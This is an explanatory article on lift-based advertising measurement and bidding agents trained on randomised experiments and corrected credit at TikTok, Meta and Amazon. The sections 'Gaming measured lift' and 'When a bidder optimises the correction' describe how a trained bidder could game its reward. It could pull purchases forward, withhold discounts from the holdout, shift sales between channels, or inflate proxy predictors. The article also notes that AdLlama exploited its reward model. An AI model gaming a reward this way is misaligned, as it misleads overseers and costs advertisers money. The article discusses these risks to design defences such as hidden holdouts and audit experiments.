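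If the reward counts only credited conversions, the apparent J is p0 + t. With the same baseline rate, this is about 0.0102, or 61 times the true figure. The undeserved credit, like the phrase that always passes, is a systematic error that an agent can learn to exploit.

Purchases are only partly analogous to a verifier's marks. A verifier's J is usually low because it makes mistakes, and a better checker can raise it. A perfectly accurate purchase record can still have a J of 0.00017, because the ad's real effect is that small. A mathematical answer is also right or wrong in itself, whereas showing an ad is right only if its average effect is worth the cost. GRPO can compare many answers to the same question, but an advertiser has to compare different people.

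## Bidders trained on randomised comparisons

An advertiser that has to compare different people can make the comparison fair by choosing at random which of its bids to submit. The lift-based bidder that Xu and colleagues tested at Yahoo learned from ordinary logs, and they used a randomised holdout only to measure the result. Later designs use randomisation in the training.

### Randomising the bids

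Lewis and Wong describe a bidder that calculates a bid for each chance to show an ad, then randomly submits or withholds it. If submitted bids win half their auctions, and people convert 0.1 percentage points more often after a submitted bid than after a withheld one, the estimated effect of seeing the ad is 0.2 points. As with a holdout, the difference is divided by the share of submitted bids that won, to correct for people who never saw the ad. The comparison stays fair even if rivals bid more for likely buyers, because rivals don't affect which bids are withheld.

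Most people see several ads, and the effect of each takes time to appear. Lewis and Wong therefore give each ad one unit of "ad stock", which it uses up as its effect takes place. An ad that works evenly over five days uses a fifth of its stock each day. The program then fits the model

conversion rate at time t = baseline rate at time t + β × ad stock used at time t

where β is the total effect of one ad. The ad stock at any moment includes what earlier ads are still contributing, so the program doesn't attribute their effect to the latest one. It can also estimate how β varies with the context, such as the size of the ad, the country, or how many ads the person saw in the past hour.

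The program bids β times the value of a conversion. If a conversion brings a profit of $50, an effect of 0.2 percentage points is worth 10 cents, so the program bids 10 cents in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The same estimate determines the credit. Suppose 10,000 people see the ad, and 10 of them would have converted each day without it. The ad causes 20 more conversions in total, half on the first day and half of the remainder on each later day.

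| Day | Conversions without the ad | Conversions caused by the ad | Credit to the ad for each conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 20% |

On the first day the ad gets half the credit for 20 conversions, which equals the 10 it caused. After two days the ad has received credit for 15, and the program adds the 5 it still expects. The program can therefore update its bids without waiting for the last conversions, but the accuracy of its forecast depends on the assumed rate of decay.

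Experimenters usually randomise people, but Lewis and Wong prefer to randomise bids. When people are randomised into two groups, a program's later bids stop being comparable between the groups, because they depend on which ads each person has already seen. However, randomising bids leaves little variation to learn from when someone passes through dozens of auctions before buying, because that person will see about the average number of ads whatever the random draws.

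Randomised data are also noisy. To keep bids stable, Lewis and Wong start from the ordinary, biased estimate and correct it only as far as the randomised data justify. In a small simulation, the corrected estimate stayed close to the biased one with 4,000 observations and close to the randomised one with 400,000. This is a sensible compromise for a bidder that can't wait for more data. But in the typical Yahoo campaign, where detecting any effect of the ad took about 830,000 people per group, such a bidder would keep favouring likely buyers for a long time.

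Lewis and Wong expect their method to improve the return on advertising significantly, but the only test they report is a simulation. A later paper credits them with validating the method on "massive real data", though their draft contains no such validation.

In 2020, the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent ran a week-long live test of three lift-based bidders on a department store's campaign. The bidders had learned from past campaigns, two of them with a statistical correction for who had been likely to see the ads, so only the evaluation was randomised. In *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, Moriwaki and colleagues report that, compared with the holdout group, store visits were 0.4% higher with the usual bidder and 1.5% to 1.8% higher with the lift-based ones. Each group had about 267,000 people, and the standard error of each difference is about 2.2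 percentage points, so the test can't show that any of the bidders had an effect.

Moriwaki and colleagues also found that an extra visit cost the advertiser about 2% as much with the lift-based bidders as with the usual bidder. But the lift-based bidders had a tenth of the usual bidder's budget, so each extra visit would have cost a tenth as much even if their ads had caused the same number of visits. The rest of the advantage comes from the difference in lift, which could be chance.

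### Conversions that arrive late and mixed together

Badanidiyuru, Feng, Li and Xu turned Lewis and Wong's idea into a reinforcement learning problem in *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Rewards*. The agent gets up to H chances to show each person an ad, and chooses a bid each time. The bid depends on how many chances ago the person last saw the ad, since a second ad right after the first may have little extra effect. The agent's reward for showing an ad is the value of the conversions the ad will cause, minus the price.

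The agent never sees this reward directly. A conversion may come long after the ad, when the person has already seen two more, and the log records only when it happened. Badanidiyuru and colleagues separate the ads' effects with a method called pairwise moment matching, which compares people who have seen the ad at exactly the same earlier chances. At the next chance, some of them see it again because the agent wins the auction, and others don't. Earlier ads affect both groups equally on average, so subtracting one group's conversions from the other's leaves only the effect of the newest ad.

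The agent makes this comparison twice before the following chance arrives. Call the extra conversions in the first half of the interval X and those in the second half Y. If the effect decays exponentially, Y/X gives the speed of decay, and the ad's total effect is

X² / (X − Y)

Suppose that for every 1,000 people who saw the newest ad, there are 4 extra conversions in the first half and 2 in the second. The agent extrapolates this halving to get a total of 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8, which matches the formula's 16 / 2. But the estimate is sensitive to noise, and would double to 16 if there were 3 extra conversions in the second half instead of 2.

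Matching also becomes harder as histories grow longer. By the twentieth chance there are 2¹⁹ (over 500,000) possible histories of wins and losses, so many people may have no match.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is the reward that a bidder with perfect knowledge from the start would expect to earn, minus what the agent earns while learning. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret after T people is at most

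H² × √T

This limit only doubles when the number of people quadruples, so the regret per person tends to zero and the agent eventually bids as well as possible. The guarantee gives little indication of how soon this happens. In practice, according to the paper, H is around 50 and T is in the millions. For a million people, the limit is 2,500 × 1,000, or 2.5 million. If each conversion counts as 1, that is 2.5 conversions per person, more than most people would ever make. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 conversions per person would take over 60 billion people. The actual regret could be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

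The proof assumes that people are alike, that an ad's effect depends on earlier ads only through the most recent one, and that the agent knows the general shape of the decay. It also assumes that no bid is certain to win, because an agent that always won would have nobody to compare with.

A less visible but more important assumption is that rivals' bids decide by chance who sees the ad. The agent relies on this after a short initial phase, whereas Lewis and Wong's agent randomises each bid. If rivals bid more for likely buyers, the people whose auctions the agent loses will be more likely to buy than those whose auctions it wins, and selection bias returns. Badanidiyuru and colleagues did not test the algorithm on real auctions, where this bias would show.

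Wen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume every bid has a fair chance of losing. As a bidder learns, it tries to win nearly every auction for people the ad persuades and lose nearly every auction for the rest, which leaves it fewer and fewer comparisons to learn from. Their algorithm tolerates some bad estimates, because an error does little harm when every reasonable bid is almost sure to win or almost sure to lose.

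With a fixed number of features describing each auction, its regret grows as √T, where T now counts auctions. The regret of a bidder that first runs a randomised experiment and then commits to the result grows as T^(2/3). For a million auctions, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Wen and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on simulated auctions. A standard algorithm that learned only from the auctions it won kept bidding too much, while theirs overbid only for about the first 7,000 auctions. They used simulated data because most bidding datasets don't record what people did after the bidder lost. They also treated rivals' bids as random, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method would work against rivals with more information.

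### Difference rewards

Researchers who train several agents as a team have a similar problem, because the outcome depends on everyone. If a team of firefighting robots puts out 12 fires and every robot receives a reward of 12, a robot that did nothing earns as much as the best one. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces a classic solution, the difference reward, to a 1999 paper by Wolpert and Tumer. Agent i receives

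Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except i's)

where G is the team's outcome. If the team would have put out 11 fires without the robot, its reward is 1. The other robots' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. Lift has the same form, with total sales as G and the ad as the action to remove.

The second term describes an outcome that didn't happen, so it has to be simulated or estimated. In 2007 Tumer and Agogino ran an air traffic simulator once more for each agent, leaving that agent out. A simulator can repeat the same random events in both runs, so that subtracting one result from the other cancels the noise along with the other agents' contributions. An advertiser has to compare different groups of people, so the random variation in both groups' purchases remains in the reward.

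Deep learning methods often learn an estimate of the second term from experience, which avoids the extra simulations but adds estimation error. Removing an agent can also disturb the rest of the system. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tests difference rewards on a system in which several agents each examine part of a medical image and another writes the final report. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the writing agent received an incomplete input it wasn't used to, so the change in reward partly measured how well it handled that input.

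Even a perfect difference reward can mislead a team. Suppose two ads reach the same person and either one alone would have persuaded them. Removing one ad changes nothing, so both agents get a reward of zero, but if both stop advertising, the sale is lost. When two ads reinforce each other, both can get credit for the same conversion, as happened with causal credit in Huang's data. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses difference rewards to credit the agents whose presence changes the result. This also takes less computation than the Shapley value, because it needs only a few calculations per task rather than one for every possible subset of agents.

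### What a holdout costs

If a share h of N people is held out, the variance of the estimated lift is proportional to

1 / (h × (1 − h) × N)

An even split gives h × (1 − h) = 0.25, and a 10% holdout gives 0.09. The 10% holdout therefore needs about 2.8 times as many people (0.25 / 0.09) for the same precision.

Advertisers often prefer small holdouts because withholding ads may cost them sales. In Lewis and Rao's typical Yahoo campaign, ads cost 14 cents per person, so if the ROI is 25%, withholding them costs the advertiser 3.5 cents of profit per person. The table shows what it takes to detect the effect at three standard errors.

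| Share held out | People needed in total | Profit missed if the ROI is 25% | Money lost on ads if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 million | $29,000 | $116,000 |
| 20% | 2.6 million | $18,000 | $289,000 |
| 10% | 4.6 million | $16,000 | $579,000 |
| 1% | 42 million | $15,000 | $5.8 million |

Reducing the holdout from half to 10% only lowers the number of people without ads from about 830,000 to 460,000, and even a smaller share can't bring it below about 413,000. The advertiser also has to show many more ads before finding out whether they work, and if they don't, the 10% holdout costs five times as much as the even split. An advertiser who is fairly sure that the ads are profitable can use a small holdout, but one who has serious doubts should hold out half.

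In *Online Causal Inference for Advertising in Real-Time Bidding Auctions*, Waisman, Nair and colleagues (2019) point out that comparisons also cost a bidder money, because it must sometimes win auctions for people on whom the ad has little effect and sometimes lose auctions for people the ad would have persuaded. Their method, developed at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, reduces this cost by shifting gradually towards the bids that look best. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid equals the average value of the ad's effect, so finding that bid also measures the effect. In simulations, the method cost much less than testing a fixed set of bids equally often.

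Lewis and Wong's bidder explores in a similar way. It re-estimates the ads' effects 10 or 20 times, giving the data different random weights each time, and picks one of these estimates at random for each bid. When the estimates disagree, the bids vary more and the bidder learns more. As the estimates agree more closely, it spends less on exploration. But it must still lose some auctions on purpose so that it can compare outcomes with and without the ad.

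*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) notes that experiments also take engineering work, and that advertisers won't set one up for every campaign. It proposes routinely holding out a random part of every audience, so that evidence accumulates during normal business and can be used to predict the effect of other ads.

### Gaming measured lift

A bidder rewarded for lift gains no advantage from finding people who would have bought anyway, but its actual reward is a difference between two groups, measured for a limited time. The bidder can raise that difference without causing more sales. Nobody has reported a bidder doing this, but these designs have mostly run in simulations, so there has been little opportunity. The examples below are inferred from how lift is calculated.

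An agent could bring forward purchases that would have come later, for instance by learning that "sale ends tonight" works well. Suppose each group has 100,000 people and the advertiser measures lift for one week.

| Purchases | First week | Second week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the ad | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Holdout | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The agent earns a reward for 200 extra sales, although the ad caused none. Pairwise moment matching would make the mistake worse, because it assumes that an effect fades smoothly after the first interval and would therefore predict further gains where there is a loss.

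Continuing to count purchases in both groups after the ads stop, and rewarding the total difference, fixes this but makes the reward noisier. If purchases in the two weeks vary independently and by the same amount, counting both weeks doubles the variance, and the advertiser needs twice as many people to detect the same effect. Measuring for longer in only a random sample of campaigns would cost the advertiser less, and would show how much of the early lift usually disappears.

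Lift also rises if the holdout buys less. An agent that controls a shop's discount emails as well as its ads could raise lift this way. If people eligible for the ads make 1,050 purchases and people in the holdout make 1,000, the lift is 50. If the agent then stops sending discounts to the holdout and purchases there fall to 900, the measured lift rises to 150 while the shop loses 100 sales. The agent could learn to do this by trial and error, without any representation of what a holdout is for.

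To keep the agent from treating the groups differently, a separate system should assign people to them and withhold the ads, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell who is in which group. Lewis and Wong's bidder calculates each bid before the random draw, which helps, but the bidder could still treat people differently afterwards if it knows which bids were withheld. Designers can also keep a second holdout that the agent can't influence. If people in the two holdouts start to buy at different rates, something other than the ads has changed. PayPal's Honey allegedly behaved differently towards likely testers. No court has ruled on the allegation, and it concerns the actions of people rather than a trained agent, but it shows why the groups should be hard to recognise.

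A short measurement window can miss harm as well as delayed purchases. Pushy ads may sell things that customers return a month later, or annoy people so much that they stop visiting the shop. Badanidiyuru and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the same ad very often can reduce conversions in practice. Designers could subtract returns and cancellations from the reward and keep a small holdout for many months. *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (2026) develops a method for estimating effects on revenue over periods much longer than a single ad. The method accounts for how a change in advertising can alter the number of ads people later see, and it divides advertisers' budgets between the versions it compares.

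The agent could also shift sales to the channel the advertiser measures. An online-only coupon may persuade a regular customer to order from the website instead of the shop, which raises online sales but not total sales. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* explains that a holdout avoids this error if the advertiser compares total purchases across all channels. But total purchases vary more than online purchases alone, so this protection also requires more data.

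Lewis and Wong suggest reducing the noise by measuring the lift in website visits and converting it into expected profit. This signal arrives faster, but the agent can game it by attracting visitors who never buy. Lewis and Wong would correct the conversion wherever data on actual profits contradict it. Profits are so noisy, though, that an agent could exploit a moderate error for a long time before the correction took effect.

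## TikTok, Meta and Amazon: correcting credited sales with experiments

Most campaigns have no experiment, only daily counts of credited conversions. Some large platforms now run experiments on a sample of campaigns, learn how the daily counts relate to lift, and use that relationship to estimate lift for the other campaigns. People can read the corrected figures in a report, or a bidding program can use them as its reward.

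### TikTok's daily correction

TikTok buys ads to attract new users, many of whom would have joined anyway. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how TikTok, where they all work, estimates the share of credited new users who fall into this group:

C = 1 − lift / credited new users

If the credit rule assigns 10,000 new users to a channel and an experiment shows the ads brought in 3,000, C is 70%. A negative C means the ads brought in more new users than the rule credited to them.

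An experiment gives C only for the channel and the days it covers. For the rest, TikTok trains a model to predict each channel's lift on each day. The model uses the calendar, the state of the channel, such as how heavily it is showing ads, and signs of how fast TikTok is growing without ads. It learns from the lift measured in past experiments, adjusted for sign-ups that would have happened later without the ads. Because daily results are noisy, the training method limits the influence of extreme ones.

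The program puts the predicted lift into the formula for C and multiplies the credited users by 1 − C. The number of credited users cancels out, so the corrected figure for a channel is the predicted lift. Crediting the channel with more people who would have joined anyway doesn't by itself raise that figure. However, TikTok also smooths the results over time. If smoothing held C at 70% while credited users jumped from 10,000 to 12,000, the corrected figure would rise from 3,000 to 3,600 even if lift hadn't changed.

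Li and colleagues compared the predictions with 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, always using a model trained only on earlier experiments. They also tested a model that estimates how closely each device or record resembles a user who came without an ad. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the error in the credited figures, and the range of errors in eight results they published in detail.

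| Method | Average error, relative to credited figures | Errors in the eight detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Credited new users | 100% | +179% to +334% |
| Device-level model | 31% | −75% to +58% |
| TikTok's correction | 9% | −7% to +10% |

An overstatement of 179% means the credit rule counted 2.79 users for each one the ads brought in. In the eight detailed results, 64% to 77% of credited users would therefore have joined anyway. The correction removed about 91% of the error. Li and colleagues excluded experiments with too few users and give no margins of error for the others, so the results don't show how well the correction works where data are scarce.

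After TikTok's teams began moving budgets in response to the corrected figures, the measured share of users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. This comparison had no control group, so other changes in TikTok's markets could explain some of the fall. The share can also fall without any increase in lift. In the example with 10,000 credited users, TikTok could reduce C from 70% to 55% by no longer paying for about 3,300 users who would have joined anyway, which would save money without adding any users.

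### Dividing the correction among campaigns

TikTok's experiments measure whole channels, but its teams set budgets for individual campaigns. A second program therefore divides the channel's undeserved credit among the campaigns. It scores each campaign on how likely its credited users were to come anyway, and deducts credit in proportion to the scores. The deductions add up to the channel's total undeserved credit, and no campaign loses more credit than it had.

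Li and colleagues warn that the results for single campaigns are allocations, not separate measurements of lift. This matters for an agent that manages one campaign. Suppose a channel has a total lift of 400 and two campaigns with equal scores. Campaign A is then credited with 200 more users, all of whom would have joined anyway. The model correctly leaves the channel's lift at 400, and the scores stay the same.

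| | Credited users | Deduction | Corrected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign A, before | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Campaign B, before | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Campaign A, after | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| Campaign B, after | 500 | 400 | 100 |

100 users' worth of credit moves from campaign B to campaign A, although neither campaign's lift has changed. The channel's total is still right, so an experiment on the whole channel wouldn't reveal the problem. The scores might prevent it if they rose quickly enough for campaign A, but TikTok's experiments don't test the scores.

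### Why a biased count can predict lift

If a credit rule always counted 1.5 times as many conversions as the ads caused, dividing its count by 1.5 would give the exact lift. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) generalize this correction in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*. They use each experiment as one example to train a model that predicts a campaign's lift from all the data the platform would have about the campaign without a holdout.

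Unlike the methods tested in the earlier Facebook studies, this one learns from experiments, which supply the correct lift for the training campaigns. A predictor only has to vary with lift across campaigns, so it can be biased or have no causal effect. For instance, a campaign's click rate may help predict lift just because it indicates what kind of people saw the ad.

The data came from 998 experiments that American advertisers ran on Meta between November 2019 and March 2020. Many measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, and Gordon and colleagues count each outcome separately, for a total of 2,226. The model predicts how many conversions the ads caused per dollar spent.

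They judge the predictions by R², which here measures what share of the variation in lift between campaigns the model predicts. More expensive campaigns get more weight. Guessing the average lift for every campaign would give an R² of 0.

| Information used | R² on campaigns not used in training |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions taken at face value, no model | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings and advertiser characteristics | 0.35 |
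| The same, plus the conversion rate of people eligible for the ad | 0.46 |
| The same, plus last-click conversions within seven days | 0.85 |
| All predictors | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions are a poor estimate of lift on their own, but they add more to the model than any other predictor. On average they overstated lift by a third. They still ranked campaigns in much the same order as measured lift did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Multiplying last-click conversions by a constant would probably close some of the gap between 0.19 and 0.88. The bias also varied by industry. Last-click conversions were on average 1.2 times the lift in e-commerce and twice the lift in travel, so a model that includes industry can improve on a single constant.

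Gordon and colleagues caution that clicks may be less informative for search ads. eBay's searchers were often planning to buy something, whereas somebody who clicks on an ad while scrolling through social media may not have been.

### New advertisers and new years

The method needs many experiments. R² was 0.37 with 50 outcomes to learn from, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. Few advertisers could run that many experiments themselves, but a platform can pool them across advertisers.

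The model was less accurate for advertisers absent from its training data, with an R² of 0.72 compared with 0.87 for advertisers included in it. The lower figure may also be a fairer measure of accuracy. If one outcome of an experiment is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can partly identify the campaign. Holding out all of an advertiser's campaigns prevents this.

Predictions also got worse over time. A model trained on campaigns from 2020 predicted other campaigns from that year with an R² of 0.81, but the R² was only 0.60 for a model trained on campaigns from 2019. The two sets of campaigns were at most a few months apart, since the data cover just four months. The 2019 campaigns ran around Christmas, which may explain part of the drop, but a platform would also have to make predictions across such seasonal changes.

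Later evidence suggests that credited conversions can understate an ad's effect as well as overstate it. According to Haus's *The Meta Report*, credit based on clicks within seven days understated the lift of Meta's ads by an average of 15% for brands that sell only directly to customers. That means about 85 conversions were credited for every 100 the ads caused. In the 2019–2020 data, a regression suggested that about 69% of last-click conversions were incremental. Applying that figure to Haus's brands would lower the estimate from 85 to 59, making it less accurate. The two samples contain different advertisers, so the difference isn't necessarily a change over time. Either way, a platform could make its estimates worse by applying an old correction to new advertisers.

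More accurate predictions don't always lead to different decisions. Gordon and colleagues considered an advertiser who continues a campaign only if it causes enough conversions per dollar. Decisions based on the full model differed from those based on experiments for 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click conversions. For purchases, with the threshold at the median campaign, the figures were about 12% and 19%, so using the model instead of last-click conversions would change the decision for at least 7% of campaigns. The gain is modest because even a large error matters only if it moves a campaign across the threshold. Most of the errors with last-click conversions made unsuccessful campaigns look successful, while the model's errors were about equally common in both directions.

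Moakler still works at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer now have positions at Amazon as well as Northwestern University, although according to the paper, the research is not associated with Amazon. Meta and Amazon both use similar methods in their own products.

### Amazon's credit system

*Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) explains how Amazon uses experiments to divide credit among ads. In its simplest example, a campaign has 1,000 last-touch conversions, but an experiment finds that the campaign caused 900 conversions. Amazon would then multiply the last-touch conversions of similar campaigns by 0.9.

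The actual system combines several credit rules, including machine learning models that estimate what each ad contributed. It chooses the combination that best predicts the results of experiments. Suppose the best combination gives last-touch credit a weight of 0.6 and a machine learning model a weight of 0.4. A customer sees a brand ad and then a product ad before buying. Last-touch credit gives everything to the product ad, and the model gives the brand ad 0.3 and the product ad 0.7. The brand ad then gets

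0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

and the product ad gets the remaining 0.88. In this example the ads still share the whole conversion, with nothing deducted for the chance that the customer would have bought anyway. That is enough to compare the two ads, but not to decide whether either was worth its price. With weights that add up to less than 1, the total credit would be smaller than the number of conversions. But for its reports to advertisers, Amazon converts credit into shares that add up to 100%, which removes that information.

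Amazon has a database of hundreds of thousands of experiments, which it keeps up to date and tries to make representative of its campaigns. This could protect it from the loss of accuracy that Gordon and colleagues found between years. However, each experiment measures a whole campaign, while Amazon applies the weights to single ads seen by single customers. Weights that predict campaign totals well may still give too much credit to ads shown to regular customers and too little to ads shown to new ones.

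Amazon also uses the corrected credits to train the models that optimise advertisers' spending, so the credits are both a measurement and a target that the models are trained to increase. The paper doesn't report how accurate the credits are or whether the models trained on them cause more sales.

### Meta's Incremental Attribution

Meta has gone further by letting advertisers choose predicted lift as the goal of an automated campaign. This setting, Incremental Attribution, became available worldwide in June 2025. Meta vice president Fred Leach told AdExchanger (*Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*) that the system had learned from thousands of past campaigns. It therefore doesn't need a new holdout for each advertiser. Gordon and colleagues write that Meta developed the system independently but that it resembles their method.

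Meta has given several figures for the improvement. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reported an average of 20% from early tests. When Meta launched the setting worldwide, it claimed 46% more incremental conversions than in business-as-usual campaigns, according to PPC Land. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the newest model was producing 24% more than the standard one. These figures may come from different comparisons, and none came with a sample size or margin of error.

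The trade bodies IAB and IAB Europe put lift reported by platforms in the weakest of their four classes of evidence. PPC Land explains that these figures rely on a platform's own rule for crediting sales instead of an independent control group. The task force that developed the classification included employees of Meta and Google.

In *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026), Haus, a company that runs advertising experiments for brands, independently compared Meta's Incremental Attribution setting with the standard one. It measured advertisers' returns with experiments instead of relying on Meta's own estimates. In some comparisons, both settings ran at the same time with equal budgets. In others, Haus compared a holdout test of Incremental Attribution with the same brand's tests of the standard setting. The table gives the return with Incremental Attribution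 divided by the return with the standard setting.

| Period | Average ratio | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 1.10 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 | 1.11 to 1.43 |

In the first year, advertisers seemed to do better with the standard setting. Haus' *Optimizing Meta Ads* reports that Incremental Attribution beat it in only 43% of early head-to-head tests. In the second year, Incremental Attribution raised the return by about 26%, close to the 24% increase in conversions that Meta reported.

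The reversal is uncertain. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the second-year ratio is about 2.3 standard errors above 1, but the change between the two years is only about 1.7 standard errors. The mix of advertisers also changed, with a much larger share of second-year tests coming from brands that sell only directly to customers. Their average ratio was 1.38, compared with 1.02 for brands that also sell through other channels. Among brands that repeated the test, some did better and others did worse.

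Still, this is the best available evidence that predicted lift can be a useful target for an automated campaign. It doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate once a program optimises for them, because Haus didn't compare them with the lift it measured. A program could exploit errors in the predictions and still get better results than it would with the target they replaced.

### When a bidder optimises the correction

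Gordon and colleagues assume that the relationship between predictors and lift is the same in new campaigns as in the experiments. Rewarding a bidder for predicted lift can change that relationship, because the bidder can earn a higher reward either by raising lift or by raising last-click conversions and other predictors without a matching rise in lift.

The loyal customer (baseline rate 10%, no lift) and the newcomer (baseline rate 1%, lift 4 percentage points) from the first example show how this can happen. Suppose the platform experiments on a campaign that shows the ad to 100 people of each kind. The ad gets credit for 15 conversions but causes only 4, so the platform multiplies all credited conversions by 4/15, or about 0.27. As before, a conversion brings in $50 and an ad costs $1.

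| | Credited conversions per 100 people | Lift per 100 people | Corrected credit per 100 people | Apparent gain per ad | True gain per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 10 | 0 | 2.67 | $0.33 | −$1.00 |
| Newcomers | 5 | 4 | 1.33 | −$0.33 | $1.00 |

The correction is exactly right for the campaign as a whole, but a bidder trained on it will show the ad to loyal customers and drop the newcomers, the opposite of what the advertiser needs. Lift then falls to zero, while the platform still reports 2.67 extra conversions for every 100 people. A bidder trained on uncorrected credit would have shown the ad to both groups.

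New experiments would reveal the error, but updating the correction factor wouldn't fix it. Since only loyal customers now see the ad, the experiments would show no lift, and the new factor would be zero. That would also reduce the newcomers' credit to zero, so the bidder would stop advertising altogether. To learn that the ads work on newcomers, the platform has to keep showing them the ad in some experiments and calculate a separate factor for each group. These factors would be 0 for loyal customers and 0.8 for newcomers, the same shares that Lewis and Wong's credit rule gives.

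Real corrections use many predictors and can separate more than two groups. But a bidder may still find differences within a group that the correction treats as uniform, such as that some newcomers already have the product in their basket.

TikTok's designers try to avoid predictors that change automatically when someone alters a budget, turns a campaign on or off, or changes the credit rule. This should make the correction harder to exploit but can also make it less informative. In the Meta data, campaign settings and advertiser characteristics predicted lift with an R² of only 0.35. Most of the improvement to 0.88 came from adding last-click conversions, which may be one of the easiest predictors to exploit because a bidder can raise them by showing ads to people who are about to buy.

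No published study shows a bidder exploiting this kind of correction, but none has directly tested for it. The campaigns that Gordon and colleagues analysed ran years before Incremental Attribution existed. At TikTok, people adjusted the budgets. Li and colleagues don't say whether the later fall in C came from new experiments or from the model's own estimates. The closest comparison is AdLlama, which learned to exploit its reward model during training.

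### Checking the correction with new experiments

To detect exploitation, a platform can keep a random holdout in some of the new bidder's campaigns and compare predicted lift with measured lift. Measurements from single campaigns are noisy, but an error the predictions share will show up in the average. Suppose each experiment measures lift with a standard error half as large as the lift. Across 100 similar campaigns, the standard error of the average is 5% of the lift, so the platform could detect a prediction that is 15% too high, a gap of three standard errors. It should also make the comparison separately for new and regular customers, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

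The gap could also grow for other reasons, such as a change of season. To check whether the new bidder is responsible, the platform could randomly assign some campaigns to it and leave others with the old one, with holdouts in both groups. If predictions become equally inaccurate in both groups, the market has probably changed. If they become too high only in the group with the new bidder, that bidder is probably raising the predictors without raising lift.

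Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms run such experiments continuously, without involving advertisers. This would produce a more representative sample than waiting for advertisers to volunteer. But the median experiment in their data lasted 28 days, and a bidder can change its behaviour much faster. A platform could limit the damage by letting a new bidder control only a small part of the budget until the first results arrive.

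Advertisers can also run their own checks, which have become cheaper. In November 2025 Google reduced the minimum budget for its lift experiments to $5,000, from figures approaching $100,000, PPC Land reports. Google's analysis now combines an experiment's results with data from past campaigns. This makes small experiments more precise, but less useful for detecting when past campaigns no longer predict current results. If ads used to work well and a new bidder has started to favour people who would buy anyway, the older data will pull the estimate towards the earlier, higher lift. To check a correction, an advertiser should also compare the treatment and control groups using only the new experiment's data, even though the result will be noisier.
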